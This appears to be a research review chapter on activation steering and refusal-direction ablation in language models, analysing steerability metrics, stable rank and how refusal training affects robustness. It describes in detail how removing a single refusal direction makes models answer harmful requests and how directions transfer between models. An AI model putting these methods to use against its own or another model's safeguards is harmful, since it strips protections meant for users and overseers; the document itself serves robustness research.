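A probe's accuracy shows only what a researcher can read from the activations, but if steering a model by adding a vector changes its answers, the vector must be altering something the model uses. Researchers have also found measurements of the activations that predict a vector's steerability. This is the best evidence that the geometry of activations can predict something about behavior.

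### From paired answers to a slope

Most studies of steerability use multiple-choice questions, because the model's preference between two answers is easy to measure. One dataset concerns the preference for immediate rewards. In an example from Braun, the model answers A or B to choose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Suppose B is the impatient answer.

The researcher runs the question through the model twice, once with B filled in as the answer and once with A. At the answer letter, in a chosen layer, the researcher records both activations and subtracts the second from the first. The average over N questions is the steering vector:

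v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) is the activation for question i with the answer that shows the behavior, and a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) is the activation with the other answer. The vector v is the difference in means, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The researcher does not scale v to length 1, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two groups' means.

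Next comes a set of new questions without answers. The researcher adds λv to the activations, where λ is the strength, and records the logit difference:

m(λ) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. If m is 0, the two answers are equally likely. If m is −2, the answer that shows the behavior has a probability of about 12 percent, counting only those two answers.

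Tan and colleagues used seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. They averaged m over the test questions at each strength and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. Because these seven strengths sum to 0 and their squares sum to 7, the slope is simply

s = Σ λ·m(λ) / 7

Suppose the averages come out as follows:

| Strength λ | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
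| Mean logit difference | −3.6 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

The products sum to 7, so the slope is 1. But the model prefers the patient answer at every strength. Even at the strongest push, the logit difference is −0.6, which gives the impatient answer a probability of about 35 percent. The slope measures how far the preference moves, not where it started or whether the answer changed.

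### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average slope can also hide large differences between inputs. Suppose a vector has a slope of +2 on 60 percent of inputs and −0.5 on the other 40 percent. Its average slope is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, the same as that of a vector with a slope of 1 on every input. Using the first vector to encourage the behavior would discourage it on 40 percent of inputs.

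Tan and colleagues found that real vectors often resemble the first one. Most of their 40 datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about personas, opinions and risky tendencies such as seeking power. They extracted vectors from 40 percent of each dataset, chose settings on 10 percent, and tested on the remaining half. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

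In every dataset, slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative, meaning that steering moved the behavior the wrong way. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. For behaviors that steered well, such as accepting a neutral change to the model's goals, the slopes tended to form one cluster around the median. Two clusters were more common for behaviors that steered badly, and sometimes one of them was below zero. The preference for immediate rewards had two clusters, and its average slope describes neither well.

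A badly chosen layer could have caused some of these failures, so Tan's team repeated the search over layers for the datasets where steering worked worst. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. But the search chose one layer for each whole dataset, and a single layer may not suit every input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best set of layers to steer varies by input. For some combinations of trait and model, strong fixed rules for choosing layers made the model perform worse than no steering did.

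### Bias toward answer letters and tokens

Some of the variation between inputs came from the format of the questions. Tan's team had shuffled the answers so that the behavior appeared equally often as A and as B, which should have prevented the vector from representing a letter instead of the behavior, but the slope still often depended on the letter. The dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals was more steerable when B was the matching answer, while one about the model's awareness of being a language model was more steerable when A was. When the options were Yes and No, models were generally easier to steer toward Yes, though this also varied by dataset. Tan and colleagues call this dependence on the answer format steerability bias.

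Such a bias can distort the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that the slope is 2.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. The average is again 1.0, but one can split the slopes into an effect on the behavior, (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.0, and a pull toward the letter B, (2.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5. On this reading, the vector does more to make the model answer B than to make it impatient.

Balancing the training data does not remove this bias, since Tan and colleagues had already balanced theirs. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter does not remove it either, because the correction changes the preference before steering, and the bias is in how steering changes that preference. The letters and the Yes or No wording explained a large share of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, and Tan and colleagues suspect there are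 further biases of this kind.

### Steering under changed prompts

To test changed prompts, Tan's team wrote one instruction encouraging each behavior and one discouraging it, such as telling the model that humans are or are not watching it. They put the instructions either in the system prompt, the standing text usually written by a developer, or before the user's question.

In two of the four tests, the vector came from plain prompts and was applied to questions with an encouraging or a discouraging user instruction. In the other two, the vector came from prompts with an encouraging system prompt and was applied to questions with a discouraging user instruction, or the reverse.

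Across datasets, the rank correlation between the slopes on the original and the changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. The slopes also fell more for Qwen than for Llama.

A weaker slope can mean that the vector transferred badly or that the behavior is harder to steer in the new setting whatever vector one uses. To separate these, Tan and colleagues defined relative steerability:

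relative steerability = slope of the old vector on the new prompts / slope of a vector extracted from the new prompts

If the old vector has a slope of 0.9 on the new prompts and a vector made from those prompts has a slope of 1.2, the relative steerability is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The team gave the vectors equal length before comparing them and left out cases with a base slope below 0.25, because the ratio would mostly reflect noise.

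Relative steerability tended to be lower when the instruction had changed the unsteered model's preference more, though the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is still unwelcome for the laboratory, because a vector from ordinary examples is least likely to carry over to the prompts it most wants to know about, those on which its intent-following copy behaves differently from usual.

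### Steerability and the dataset

Datasets ranked similarly by slope across models. Tan and colleagues compared Llama's slopes with Qwen's over the 40 datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. On the original prompts, one model's ranking therefore accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other's. They also found high correlations for every pairing with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, which extends the result well above 14 billion parameters. The correlations between Llama and Qwen were lower, at 0.465 and 0.491, when datasets were ranked by how uneven their slopes were.

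Tan's team concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. This makes it even harder to compare two targets measured on different examples. If the slopes for intent-following and fixed values were 2 and 1, the difference might come mostly from the two sets of questions rather than from the two trained copies.

Because each behavior had only one dataset, a result could reflect either the behavior or the particular questions used to test it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behavior might not respond to steering because the dataset is too small or poorly written, because the model doesn't represent the behavior linearly, or because the model treats what the researchers regard as one behavior as several. Testing each behavior with several independently written datasets would help to separate properties of the behavior from those of the questions.

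As with d′, comparing each copy with the base model would partly avoid the problem. Suppose the intent questions give a slope of 1.8 in the base model, 2.1 in the intent-following copy and 1.7 in the other copy. The increase of 0.3 in the intent-following copy would be attributable to training if it exceeded the variation between repeated training runs.

### Agreement among the training examples

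Tan's results do not explain why steering works so much better on some datasets than on others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), and Braun's related thesis looked for an explanation in the activations used to build the vector. They tested 36 of the datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with 250 training examples and 500 test questions per dataset. At a strength of 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

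Each pair of answers gives its own activation difference, Δᵢ, and the vector v is the average of these. Directional agreement measures how closely the individual differences point along their average:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(Δᵢ, v)

The average was 0.48 for the six most steerable datasets and fell with each group to 0.19 for the six least steerable. Across datasets, Braun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.76 between agreement and the average effect of steering, and of −0.78 between agreement and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. In the thesis, d′ along the steering vector also had a statistically significant correlation with both outcomes. The correlation between agreement and d′ was 0.71.

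Steering adds the same vector to every activation. If the activations for the two kinds of answer form tight, well-separated clusters, one vector can move most activations from one cluster to the other, but no single vector works for all of them if the individual differences between the two kinds point in many directions.

Part of the 0.76 may come from how the experiment defines strength, however. The length of v is the average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos(Δᵢ, v), so if the individual differences all have about the same length L,

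‖v‖ ≈ L × agreement

An agreement of 0.48 gives a vector about 2.5 times as long as an agreement of 0.19. Braun's measurements fit this. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about 2 times as long as the vector, and the formula gives 2.1. In the least steerable, it was more than 4 times as long, and the formula gives 5.3. A strength of 1 therefore changes the activations much more in a dataset with high agreement, and it would have a larger effect even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions. Dividing each effect by the length of its vector would correct for this.

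The correlation with wrong-way steering is better evidence, because making a vector longer does not normally reverse its effect. Agreement among the training examples seems to give some indication of how reliably the vector works.

Braun also measured separation along two directions fitted to classify the activations, one from logistic regression and one from linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for how activations vary within each class. The two classes barely overlapped along these directions, even in the least steerable datasets. But Braun fitted both classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same activations. A linear classifier can separate almost any labeling of so few examples in so many dimensions, including a random one. The d′ from linear discriminant analysis did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering vector.

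Braun's result shows that geometry can predict behavior, but only in a narrow case. In one 7-billion-parameter chat model, agreement and d′ predict how strongly and how reliably a vector will shift the preference between two given answers on new questions from the same dataset. As Braun notes, the evidence is also correlational. A coherent linear representation of the behavior could produce both the high agreement and d′ and the successful steering.

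### Seven ways of writing the examples

Better training examples might produce better vectors. Braun compared seven types of training prompts, made by combining an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. The format of the test questions stayed the same.

Across the seven prompt types, the average effect over datasets ranged from 0.58 to 1.30 logits, and between 29 and 43 percent of questions moved the wrong way. Braun describes the seven types as performing similarly, although the largest average is more than twice the smallest. For the same behavior, the average cosine between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A behavior can therefore have several quite different steering vectors, and the direction a laboratory finds for intent-following would depend partly on how it wrote its examples.

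Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were mostly easy to steer with the others, with many of the correlations above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much lower, and some were negative. So two vectors for one behavior can have similar average effects and still succeed on different questions. Similarly, the failure rates of Chang's safety-trained models did not indicate which prompts they failed on.

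Higher directional agreement did not clearly lead to better steering in this comparison. Instructions and worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no filled-in answer, 10 pairs were usually enough to produce a vector almost identical to one from the full set. Vectors from instructions alone moved fewer questions the wrong way than those from filled-in answers alone (29.2 percent compared with 33.2 percent), but their average effect was smaller (0.91 logits compared with 1.30). The test format was closest to the filled-in type, which may have given that type an advantage.

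A likely reason for the high agreement is that the same instruction preceded every question. The instruction's wording would then add nearly the same component to every difference, whether or not that component had much to do with the behavior. If so, agreement is a fair way to compare datasets that share a format, but a researcher can also raise it just by repeating the same sentence in every prompt. If the laboratory used instructions for one target and filled-in answers for the other, the target with instructions would probably appear to have the more coherent direction.

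### Newer models and free text

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose which layer to steer in three newer models. They calculated d′ at 22 layers for five behaviors, with 300 training examples each. Finding the best layer by trial took 110 steered runs per behavior, with five strengths tested at each layer. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and recovered 97 percent.

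The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer matching the behavior. Each cell shows the result without steering, the result at the layer with the highest d′, and, in brackets, the result at the best layer.

| Behavior | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for immediate rewards | 24 → 98 (98) | 68 → 86 (100) | 34 → 90 (92) |
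| Corrigibility | 44 → 84 (92) | 86 → 100 (100) | 32 → 78 (90) |
| Hallucination | 32 → 72 (96) | 36 → 48 (80) | 28 → 48 (66) |
| Survival instinct | 68 → 80 (84) | 46 → 78 (78) | 48 → 80 (80) |
| Sycophancy | 54 → 76 (78) | 86 → 82 (88) | 62 → 74 (74) |

These results do not replicate Braun's correlation, because they compare layers within one behavior, whereas Braun compared behaviors at one layer. They do show that d′ can guide steering on models other than Llama 2. It is harder to say how much d′ helped, because the comparison did not include steering every behavior at one fixed middle layer, and Tan's team found that a single layer suited many datasets.

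The table also gives some reason to doubt that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The preference for immediate rewards was among Braun's nine least steerable behaviors, but on Gemma it had the largest gain in the table. Steering increased sycophancy by 22 percentage points on Gemma and reduced it by 4 on Llama 3.1, where it had started at 86 percent and had little room to rise. These measurements differ from Tan's slope because Hundia and colleagues chose the layer for each behavior, used strengths of up to 10, and counted the answers the model chose. Each test also had only 50 questions, so a single answer changes the result by 2 percentage points. Even so, a ranking of behaviors from one model may not hold on another.

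Results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to ordinary writing. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier work, including the paper by Rimsky and colleagues that introduced the steering method, for the claim that a model's multiple-choice preferences generally correlate with its behavior in free text. Hundia and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that vectors from multiple-choice questions transferred to free text only to a limited extent. Both claims can be true, because a model's preferences could carry over to free text even if the vectors do not.

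Hundia's team therefore built new vectors from free text. They had each model answer the same prompts twice, using the system prompt to tell it to show the behavior one time and its opposite the other, and kept 128 pairs of responses per behavior for training. They took activations averaged over the response, at its last token, or just before it began. The three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 90 to 100 percent of the best improvement, depending on which activations the team used.

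Success on single inputs was harder to predict. In multiple choice, the position of an output's activation along the steering direction helped predict whether steering had worked on that question, as long as d′ was high. The abstract of *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, covers only Gemma and presents this as useful guidance for judging individual cases. In free text, across the three models, the prediction worked for some combinations of behavior, model and token position and failed for others. So d′ can help choose a layer for free-text steering, but the activations did not reliably predict which prompts steering would work on.

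*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a predictor of steering effectiveness that needs no training. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens those activations already favor. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts and five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the resulting score correlated with steering effectiveness at 0.86 to 0.91, and its correlation for choosing the layer was 0.63 to 0.92. Hundia and colleagues point out that the score requires a single correct token, so it would not work for sycophancy or open-ended text. It would be no easier to apply to intent-following, which has no single correct token either.

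### From steerability to robustness

All these predictors forecast how steerable the model is. A high slope could reflect a clear internal representation, but it could also mean that the behavior is easy to suppress, and the slope alone does not show how easy.

Some arithmetic shows what is missing. Suppose a model prefers the trained answer by a logit difference of m(0), and that pushing against the behavior lowers this difference in a straight line with slope s. The preference disappears at a strength of

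λ* = m(0) / s

For a given starting preference, a steeper slope makes the behavior easier to reverse. If the intent-following copy starts at 6 with a slope of 3, its preference disappears at a strength of 2. If the other copy starts at 3 with a slope of 1, its preference disappears at a strength of 3. The intent-following copy loses its preference at a lower strength because its steerability is higher, even though its initial preference is stronger.

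But strength is a multiple of each vector's own length. If the intent vector has length 10 and the other has length 4, the activations must move a distance of 20 to reverse the first preference and only 12 to reverse the second. Ranking by distance therefore puts the intent-following copy first. Neither ranking is obviously right, because how far an attacker can push the activations depends on the attack. A jailbreak prompt may also change the activations mostly in other directions, in which case neither number would be much help in predicting its effect.

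The slope also combines pushes toward the behavior with pushes away from it. Suppose a strength of +1 raises the logit difference by only 0.5, because the model already strongly prefers the trained answer, and a strength of −1 lowers it by 4. A line fitted to those two points and the starting point has a slope of 2.25, which understates how easily steering can weaken the behavior. Only pushes away from the behavior matter for robustness. Hundia's team used only positive strengths, so their results do not cover these pushes.

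Low steerability doesn't show that a behavior is robust either. A vector that moves 40 percent of inputs the wrong way is a poor tool for suppressing the behavior, but another vector or a prompt might still suppress it. Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons why some behaviors are unsteerable, including badly written questions. Any of these could produce a slope near zero, even for a behavior that fails under the first jailbreak tried.

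Tan's data might allow a small test of the connection between steerability and robustness. The team recorded how far an instruction moved the unsteered model's preference. When the instruction discourages a behavior, this shift is a simple measure of how well the tendency holds under a changed prompt. The team compared the shift with relative steerability, but comparing it with steerability itself would show whether the behaviors that are easiest to steer are also the easiest to suppress with an instruction. The result would be only indirect evidence about trained behaviors, since many of the datasets concern things like an interest in music or belief in a religion, which developers probably didn't try to instill.

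Some research connects steering with robustness through steering's side effects. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering with a sycophancy direction also made a model less willing to affirm true statements, such as that the earth is round. It also cites evidence that vectors for behaviors with no apparent connection to safety can shift the success rate of jailbreaks. Hundia and colleagues similarly cite work by Goyal and Daumé, who found that steering can affect a model's robustness even when it achieves its intended purpose. In these cases, steering itself changed how easily the model failed, so they don't show whether a more steerable behavior is easier or harder to break in an unsteered model. Testing that would require measuring how steerable behaviors are and then attacking them without steering.

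## The size of an ablation effect

A steerability slope combines the effects of pushing a model toward a behavior and pushing it away. In ablation, the researcher only removes a direction from the model's activations, then counts how often the behavior still occurs. This is closer to the laboratory's question about its two copies, because the edit is itself a kind of attack.

### Removing a component

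Ablation sets an activation's projection onto the direction to zero. A later layer could write the removed component back, so researchers usually repeat the edit at every layer and every token position. For refusal,

ablation effect = refusal rate before ablation − refusal rate after ablation

If a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests before ablation and 15 percent afterward, the effect is 80 percentage points. The effect is negative if ablation increases refusal. It cannot exceed the starting rate, so a model that goes from 30 percent to zero has an effect of only 30 points, even though it no longer refuses any of the requests. Dividing the effect by the starting rate gives the share of refusals lost, which is 84 percent for the first model and 100 percent for the second, so this score ranks the two models in the opposite order.

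Ablation avoids one problem with steering, because its effect does not depend on the length of the difference in means. But it can move a harmful request's projection past the value typical of harmless requests. If harmful requests have an average projection of 8 onto the direction and harmless ones an average of 3, ablation sets both to 0, a value that ordinary prompts may rarely produce.

### One direction in 13 models

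The idea that refusal depends on one direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and each template token after the instruction. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one of these differences as the direction. It had to suppress refusal when removed, produce refusal when added, and otherwise change the model's behavior as little as possible.

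Without any edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark. Ablating the chosen direction lowered the refusal rate in every model family and led to unsafe answers. The team scored refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method would count nonsense as a non-refusal, so they also had a classifier judge whether each answer was harmful. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions. In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

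The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model from each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics the models refuse.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its result as an existence proof and acknowledges that there are probably better ways to find the direction. It also leaves open what the direction represents, which could be harm or danger instead of refusal. The researchers chose each model's vector partly because ablating it worked. This matters when comparing models, because the result shows that each model has some direction with a large effect, not how large the effect would be for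 a direction chosen in advance.

### What a large or small effect could mean

A large effect is good evidence that the direction has a causal role in the behavior, which no probe can show. But it may mean that the behavior depends on a single point of failure. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has this weakness. In four models, ablating one direction sharply raised the share of 200 harmful prompts that got harmful answers. They accept earlier evidence that refusal involves several features, but point out that the extra features offer no protection if losing one ends refusal. They call such a mechanism fail-open, an engineering term for a safeguard that lets everything through when part of it breaks.

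The size of an ablation effect alone reveals little about a model's robustness to attacks. In an invented example, three models refuse based on two internal signals, both of which are present on every harmful request. Model A refuses when signal 1 is present, model B when either signal is present, and model C only when both are. Ablation removes signal 1. A jailbreak suppresses each signal on 30 percent of prompts.

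| Model | Refuses when it has | Refusals lost to ablation | Jailbreak success if the signals fail independently | Jailbreak success if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signal 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| B | Either signal | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| C | Both signals | 100% | 51% | 30% |

Ablation shows whether the model needs a signal, but not how often a prompt will suppress that signal. A and C have the same ablation effect, even though C can be much easier to jailbreak. Ablation has no effect on B, but B's second signal protects it against the jailbreak only if the prompt that suppresses the first signal leaves the second in place.

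A small effect is even harder to interpret. It may mean redundancy, as in model B, but it may also mean that the researcher estimated the direction badly or that the behavior was weak to begin with. For example, Labunets tested the base version of OLMo 2 1B, before any safety training, and it refused very few harmful prompts. Ablation therefore had almost no effect, even though the model's refusal was not robust.

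### The wrong layer, and plain damage

A poor choice of layer can make the effect of ablation look much smaller than it is. Before ablation, the twelve models that Chang and colleagues studied closely failed to refuse 22 to 30 percent of plain harmful requests. Ablation raised this to between 80 and 98 percent when the team chose a layer and token position separately for each model. When they used one layer and position for all twelve, eight models reached 90 to 95 percent, but the other four, which all came from the same base model, reached only 43 to 51 percent.

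For those four models, the ablation effect was 19 to 26 points at the shared layer and 71 to 73 points at their own layers. A researcher who used only the shared layer might conclude that one pretraining run had produced much more robust refusal than the others. Choosing the layer separately for each model does not always give the largest effect, since one model reached 80 percent at its own layer and 95 percent at the shared one.

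An edit can also reduce refusal by causing general damage to the model. The usual control is to remove random directions instead. In the three models where Chang's team tried this, the non-refusal rate changed by at most 2.5 points. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B unchanged. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, however, it raised the attack success rate from 22 to 45 percent. Some of the ablation effect in a small model may therefore come from general damage.

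Random directions are also a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, and the refusal direction may account for far more. A fairer control would remove a direction that is unrelated to refusal but accounts for as much of the activations' squared length.

Removing a direction for intent-following might make the copy worse at understanding what its user means. It would then follow the user's intent less often even if its disposition to do so had not changed, so the laboratory would need to check separately that the ablated copy still understands the request. Refusal is easier to distinguish from such damage, because a model can stop refusing and still score as well as before on mathematics.

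Even when the layer is right and ablation doesn't damage the model, removing one direction may leave refusals that removing several would eliminate. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that on Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating the difference in means gave an attack success rate of 65 percent, while ablating the most effective set of five directions gave 96 percent.

### Directions from other models

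In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used ablation to compare training methods. They started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety tuning, and made two more versions using different kinds of adversarial training. Adversarial training disturbs a model while it learns, so that it behaves well despite the disturbance. Embedding-space adversarial training disturbs the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens, while latent adversarial training disturbs activations deeper in the model, in this case at layer 4.

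Abbas and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They ablated it, then tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1 percent, the ordinary model 20.4 percent, and the latent-trained model 16.9 percent. They describe the latent-trained model as notably worse than the ordinary one, but that gap is about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The embedding-trained model's lead over the other two is much too large to be explained by chance.

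To see why the models differed, the team applied singular value decomposition to the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This method finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variance in the latent-trained model, compared with 54 percent in the ordinary model and 49 percent in the embedding-trained one. Latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the team had expected it to spread refusal over more. They infer that a single vector captures more of the latent-trained model's refusal and therefore works better for removing it.

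Abbas and colleagues also ablated each model with directions from the other models, and the comparison then looks quite different. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model tested | Its own direction | The ordinary model's direction | The latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
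| Latent adversarial training | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The embedding-trained model looks robust only against ablating its own direction. Ablating either of the other two directions removed more of its refusals, so the figure of 38.1 percent mostly reflects a poor vector. The ranking changes when the latent-trained model's direction is ablated in all three models. The latent-trained model then keeps the most refusals and the ordinary model the fewest, with a gap of 6.2 points, about 2.9 times its standard error. The latent-trained model's 3.3-point lead over the embedding-trained model could be due to chance.

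Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training involves a trade-off, making the model more resistant to other models' directions but more vulnerable to its own. The table also fits a simpler account. The latent-trained model yields the direction that best removes refusal from each of the three models, and it also withstands that direction better than the other two do. An attacker would use whichever direction works best, so the lowest number in each row is a better guide to robustness than the number for the model's own direction. Even that number may be too high, since a search for the most damaging change to the activations might find one worse than any of these three directions.

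Their paper gives refusal rates only after ablation. The size of an ablation effect is the change from the rate before ablation, so we can use these numbers to compare the effects in the three models only if all three started at the same rate.

Swapping directions works here because all three models share the same pretraining. In one of Chang's models, a direction from another copy of the same base model raised non-refusal as much as the model's own direction did. A direction from a different pretraining run produced only 2.5 percent of that rise. After the team rotated this direction to fit the target model's activation space, it produced 79 percent. In 11 of the 12 models, rotated directions produced at least half the rise that the model's own direction did.

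The laboratory's two copies come from one base model, so it could train several copies for each target, ablate each copy with the directions from the others trained for that target, and record the lowest rate at which the behavior persists. A badly estimated direction would then be less likely to make one target look robust. Swapping directions between the two targets would be less informative, because there is no reason to expect a direction for fixed values to remove intent-following.

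### Stable rank

The shares of variance in Abbas's comparison suggest that refusal is easier to ablate when it lies along fewer directions. Labunets tested this idea using stable rank. Take the activation for each harmful request, subtract the average activation for harmless ones, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. Then

stable rank of M = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ's are the singular values of M, from largest to smallest. Each σ² is the total squared length of the rows along one direction of the decomposition. If the squared values are 8, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 10/8, or 1.25, and most of the difference lies along one direction. Three equal values would give a stable rank of 3.

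In Abbas's comparison, the first direction's share was 43.8 percent in the embedding-trained model, 49.4 percent in the ordinary model and about 54 percent in the latent-trained one. If these are shares of squared singular values, their inverses are the stable ranks, about 2.3, 2.0 and 1.9. The models with higher stable ranks withstood their own directions better. But the latent-trained model, which had the lowest stable rank, kept the most refusals when the latent-trained model's direction was used against all three. Stable rank may therefore predict how well a model's own direction works, but not how well the model resists a more effective one.

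Stable rank also has a connection to the directional agreement that went with reliable steering in Braun's experiments. Suppose all N differences have the same length L. Their squared lengths add up to NL². Their average has length L × agreement, so the total squared length along that average is at least N × L² × agreement², and σ₁² is at least as large. Dividing gives

stable rank ≤ 1 / agreement²

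An agreement of 0.8 therefore means the stable rank is at most 1.56. When the differences agree closely, steering tends to be reliable, but refusal also lies mostly along one direction, which Labunets links to easier ablation. A laboratory that counted high agreement as a sign of robustness could therefore be wrong, because high agreement may indicate that refusal is less robust.

### How refusals begin

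Labunets traced low stable rank partly to the data used to teach refusal. Many training refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets measured this repetition with a matrix that has a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else.

Each row has only one 1, so any two columns are perpendicular, and the squared length of a column is the number of refusals that start with that token. These counts are the squared singular values. They add up to the number of refusals N, so

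stable rank of the first tokens = N / (count of the most common first token)

If 80 refusals all start with the same token, the stable rank is 80/80, or 1. If eight different tokens each start ten refusals, it is 80/10, or 8. The most common first token matters most. If 45 refusals start with "I" and the other 35 are spread over seven other tokens, the stable rank is only 80/45, or about 1.8, even though there are still eight different first tokens.

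Training could carry this repetition into the activations. In the final layer, a training step on the first token of a refusal tends to move the activation by an amount proportional to

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

where w_r is the output vector for the refusal's first token and the terms in brackets average the output vectors of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. If every refusal begins with "I", every step includes the same w_r. With varied openings, the steps point in more directions, unless the average in brackets outweighs the difference.

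Labunets checked whether this also holds in earlier layers by applying one tiny training step per prompt to the finished OLMo 2 1B model. In a middle layer, steps toward refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps toward random English words moved them the opposite way. The changes from refusals had a stable rank between about 1 and 3, close to that of the refusal activations. This is consistent with refusal training having shaped the direction, although each step toward a refusal trained the model on only the refusal's first token.

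### Varied openings and ablation

Two experiments connect stable rank to the ablation effect. In the first, Labunets left the model unchanged and chose nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The training data paired each prompt with a refusal, and the number of different first tokens among these refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. Sets with more first tokens had a higher stable rank, and on them ablation removed slightly fewer refusals and led to fewer harmful answers.

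This experiment compared sets of prompts on a single model, so it shows that the choice of test prompts can change the ablation effect without any change to the model. A set with more varied refusals may also cover more varied topics, in which case one average direction will fit each prompt less well.

In the other experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions it had previously answered. Each training run used refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and the refusals were split as evenly as possible among them. The formula gives first-token stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3. To compare the models at similar levels of refusal, Labunets used the earliest checkpoint in each run that refused at least 60 percent of the questions. At that checkpoint, models trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer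 of their refusals.

This is better evidence that varied openings make refusal harder to ablate, because the questions stayed the same and the starting rates were similar. Similar starting rates matter because a model that refuses less often has fewer refusals to remove. But the effect changed a great deal during training, peaking in a narrow window and then declining. The peak was 55 percentage points for 8 openings and 37.5 for 16, which would correspond to 22 and 15 lost refusals on 40 questions. A measurement at an arbitrary checkpoint could therefore reflect the stage of training more than the variety of the openings.

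Labunets estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test its removal. This favors the attacker, so the results do not show how well the direction would work on new prompts. Labunets also doubts that varied openings would be a complete defense, and did not test attacks that remove several directions. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, an attacker who removed all three might still suppress it.

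### Similar geometry with different effects

The released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B give a reason not to treat stable rank as a measure of robustness. They include the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, one further trained on preferences between answers, and later ones trained by reinforcement learning. Labunets used 60 harmful prompts to estimate refusal directions at each of these stages.

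All the versions after the base model refused nearly every prompt before ablation. Their refusal directions were closely aligned, and their stable ranks largely overlapped across layers. Yet ablation removed far fewer refusals from the version fine-tuned on example answers than from the later ones, a difference that neither the starting refusal rate nor these geometric measurements explain.

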